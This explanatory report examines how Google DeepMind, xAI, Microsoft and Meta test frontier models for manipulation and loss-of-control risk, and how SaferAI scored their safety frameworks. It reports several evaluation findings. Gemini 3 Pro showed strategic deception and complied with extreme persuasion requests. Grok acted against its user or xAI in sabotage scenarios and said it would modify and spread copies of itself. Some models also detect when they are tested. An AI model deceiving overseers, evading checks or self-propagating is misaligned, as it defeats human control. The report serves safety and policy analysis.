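Outside tests of Gemini 3 Pro produced different results on how readily it helps with harmful persuasion. Testers working with Google sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and reported a low rate of overtly harmful answers. The research organisation FAR.AI found that the model complied with almost every persuasion request in its evaluation, on topics that included radicalisation and child sexual abuse. FAR.AI's *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on extreme topics.

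The results may conflict because the tests used different prompts, since a test of direct requests to persuade will find more compliance than a broader one. Neither test shows whether the model's arguments would have convinced anyone. But FAR.AI's finding suggests that in late 2025 Google was better at measuring manipulation than at preventing it.

### What the results can change

Under Google's rules, a model's severe risk is acceptable if the model reaches none of the critical levels. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none and was acceptable to release. Google considered manipulation in that decision but found no reason in the results to delay.

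Google's handling of cyber offence shows what might happen if a model did reach the alert threshold for manipulation. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, which put it above the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google then tested it on 13 more realistic challenges that simulated whole attacks. The model completed none, so Google decided it was still below the critical level and kept its existing safeguards.

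If a model reached the critical level for manipulation, Google would have to write a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards had made the risk acceptable. Senior reviewers would have to approve the safety case before a public release. They could consider whether rival models were equally capable and had weaker safeguards, so Google could argue that its model would add little danger if another company had already released a very persuasive one.

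Private thresholds are also easy to change. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached Google's CBRN alert threshold. Google then revised its method to reflect real-world harm more closely, and Gemini 3 Pro was below the new threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on one set of biology tasks. The new method may well be more accurate, but outsiders can't check this without seeing both thresholds.

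### Google's tests for loss of control

Google had tests for loss of control before it had rules for using the results. Its 2025 framework described two levels of "instrumental reasoning" at which a model might be able to undermine human control. Google called the levels illustrative and set no criteria for accepting the risk.

The tests cover two abilities, stealth and situational awareness. In the stealth tests, a model has to achieve a forbidden aim without raising suspicion. In one, it works in customer support and can close more tickets by breaking the rules, but an automated checker sometimes looks for violations. The situational awareness tests examine whether a model can work out how it has been set up and use that knowledge. In one, a setting limits the length of the model's answers, and the model can finish its task only by finding and changing that setting.

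Gemini 3 Pro solved 1 of 4 stealth challenges and 3 of 11 on situational awareness. External testers also found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts replied that this was unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was too poor at stealth and situational awareness.

That reply depends on those abilities staying weak, and some of them soon improved. By February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always solved three situational-awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Google DeepMind said the model's results on the other challenges were inconsistent and that it remained below the alert threshold.

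Two months later, version 3.1 of the framework gave these tests a formal role. It turned the lower of the two old levels into a tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness" and kept almost the same wording. Once a model reaches this level, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model or using it internally for high-risk work. Version 3.1 has no counterpart to the higher level, which was for a model that could undermine control even while people monitored its reasoning.

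In a post, a member of the GovAI research group welcomes the change in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* but calls the definition of the new level "notably vague". The framework doesn't say which evaluations would show that a model had reached that level. The post also says that too little is public about who can block a release, which would matter for manipulation as well.

### xAI's tests of Grok

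xAI tested for manipulation before it added the risk to its framework. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, has a section headed "Harmful manipulation". The framework in force at the time didn't list that risk, and xAI added it twelve weeks later.

The card describes the danger as models that are "superhuman at manipulating the beliefs of humans" and could run large disinformation campaigns. Its only test for this danger is MakeMeSay, a word game developed by OpenAI. One model has 15 turns to make another model say a secret codeword without using the word first, and loses if the other model guesses it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini, compared with 13% for the older Grok 4.

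xAI reasons that a model that does badly on such a simple test is unlikely to be dangerously persuasive. This would be a good argument if the game and political persuasion needed the same skills. But the game rewards steering a conversation towards one word, and the opponent is a small AI model. A campaign has to change what people believe, which might depend more on good arguments, emotional appeals or knowledge of the listener. Grok could lose nearly every game and still be good at those.

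The tests for loss of control are broader:

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Lying under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 27% |
| Changing an answer to agree with a mistaken user | 7% | 4% |
| Acting against the user in sabotage scenarios | 23% | 14% |
| Acting against xAI in sabotage scenarios | 12% | 4% |

Grok 4.20 did better than its predecessor on all four. Its MASK result was well within the 50% limit in xAI's framework at the time. For this one measure, xAI had a published threshold, a test and a rule for release. xAI removed the limit in its June framework.

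The other results have no published standard to compare them with, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI considers it acceptable that Grok acted against the user in 14% of sabotage scenarios, or what rate would stop a release. These scenarios are deliberately extreme, and some give the model evidence that its operator is about to cause serious harm. When testers asked what Grok would do without any duties or constraints, its answers included modifying itself, increasing its intelligence and spreading copies of itself. xAI had treated a drive to spread as a warning sign in its first draft framework, but the card includes no response to this finding.

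xAI's overall judgement is that, with safeguards, Grok 4.20 does not pose "significantly more risk than prior generations of models". Comparing each model only with the previous one is a weak standard, because many small increases could add up to a large one.

### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft's February 2026 framework has no levels to test either loss of control or manipulation against, and Amazon's Nova evaluations had no separate standard for loss of control. Meta's framework does set rules for loss of control, and the company's July 2026 rating of "moderate or lower" for Muse Spark 1.1 allowed the model to go ahead. The framework has no comparable rules for manipulation.

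### How an independent study scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, looks more broadly at the gap between naming a risk and managing it. The researchers scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored each part, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

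The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Thresholds belong to the second group, which covers how much risk a company will accept and how it measures that risk. A criterion scores 0% if the framework doesn't mention it and 100% if the framework meets the highest possible standard. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

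| Framework | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 47% | 39% |

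Google was the only company that covered all four areas the researchers looked for: CBRN, cyber offence, manipulation, and loss of control or automated research. Meta's list was shorter, but Meta scored higher on risk analysis, so a longer list did not guarantee better thresholds.

The last row shows what a company would score if it copied its peers' best practice on every criterion. This score is lowest for risk analysis, so companies have the least to learn from each other there. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, as Google does in its manipulation level.

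Most companies didn't explain why they had left out particular risks, and none scored above 10% for having a process to discover new kinds of risk. This is a problem for the Code because its drafters relied on companies to find risks beyond the four it names.

The low scores need careful interpretation because the researchers chose a demanding standard and SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, write its framework. The researchers also scored only what the frameworks promise, so Google got no credit for its study with 610 people. A company could score well for having a threshold even if the threshold was far too high. Several frameworks, including Anthropic's and Google's, have changed since the scoring.

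In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. The report has separate sections on manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, which broadly supports the Code's choice of risks. They also warn that testing before release has become less reliable because models now more often detect that they are being tested. A threshold for loss of control is of little use if a model behaves well only when it detects a test.

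### Why persuasion is not yet a measure of large-scale harm

Researchers can measure persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

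These are much harder comparisons than a set of flashcards. The result also affects where a company could set its tiers. Some systems may already be more persuasive than a trained campaigner. A signatory that set its tier for future models at that level could then need a higher one, because the Code requires at least one tier that its models haven't reached.

A donation to charity isn't a harm, though, and several things have to happen before persuasive conversations damage a society. Suppose a campaign contacts a million people and 2% of them have a full conversation with its chatbot. If one in ten of those 20,000 people changes their mind, and half of them still hold the new view a month later, the campaign has gained 1,000 supporters. That could decide a close local election but would make little difference in a national one.

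A model that was twice as persuasive would double the gain to 2,000, but so would reaching twice as many people with the old model. An experiment measures only how persuasive the model is. The gain also depends on how many people the campaign can reach, how long the effect lasts, and whether opponents use the same tools. Experiments on members of the public are also weak evidence of how a model would affect the high-stakes decision-makers in the Code's definition, who have advisers and more reason to be suspicious.

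To turn a persuasion score into a threshold, a company needs a model of how the harm would happen. Google has developed this kind of model further for cyberattacks than for manipulation. For cyberattacks, it studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and asked experts what each stage had cost, to estimate how much an AI system would save an attacker. For manipulation, it started from a published classification of harms and asked its own experts which areas seemed most at risk.

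### Whether immature science justifies naming a risk first

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all describe their work on manipulation as early or exploratory. A company could reasonably argue that it should name the risk now and add a threshold once it knows what to measure. A poor threshold can also do harm, because a model that passes an irrelevant test looks safer than it is, as Grok's result on MakeMeSay illustrates.

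The Code doesn't allow this delay, because its requirement for measurable tiers has no exception for named risks that are hard to measure. A signatory with a model in the systemic-risk class has to define tiers for these risks, though its first attempt can be rough because it can revise the tiers as it learns more.

Google showed in 2025 that a developer could set a threshold for a named risk and test for it. It published a provisional level within three months of the Code and results from tests with human participants two months later. The level is too vague to count as measurable on its own, so whether Google meets the Code probably depends on its alert threshold and what it has told the AI Office about that threshold. Other companies could do the same and also publish their alert thresholds, such as the odds ratio against trained human persuaders that would trigger a closer assessment.
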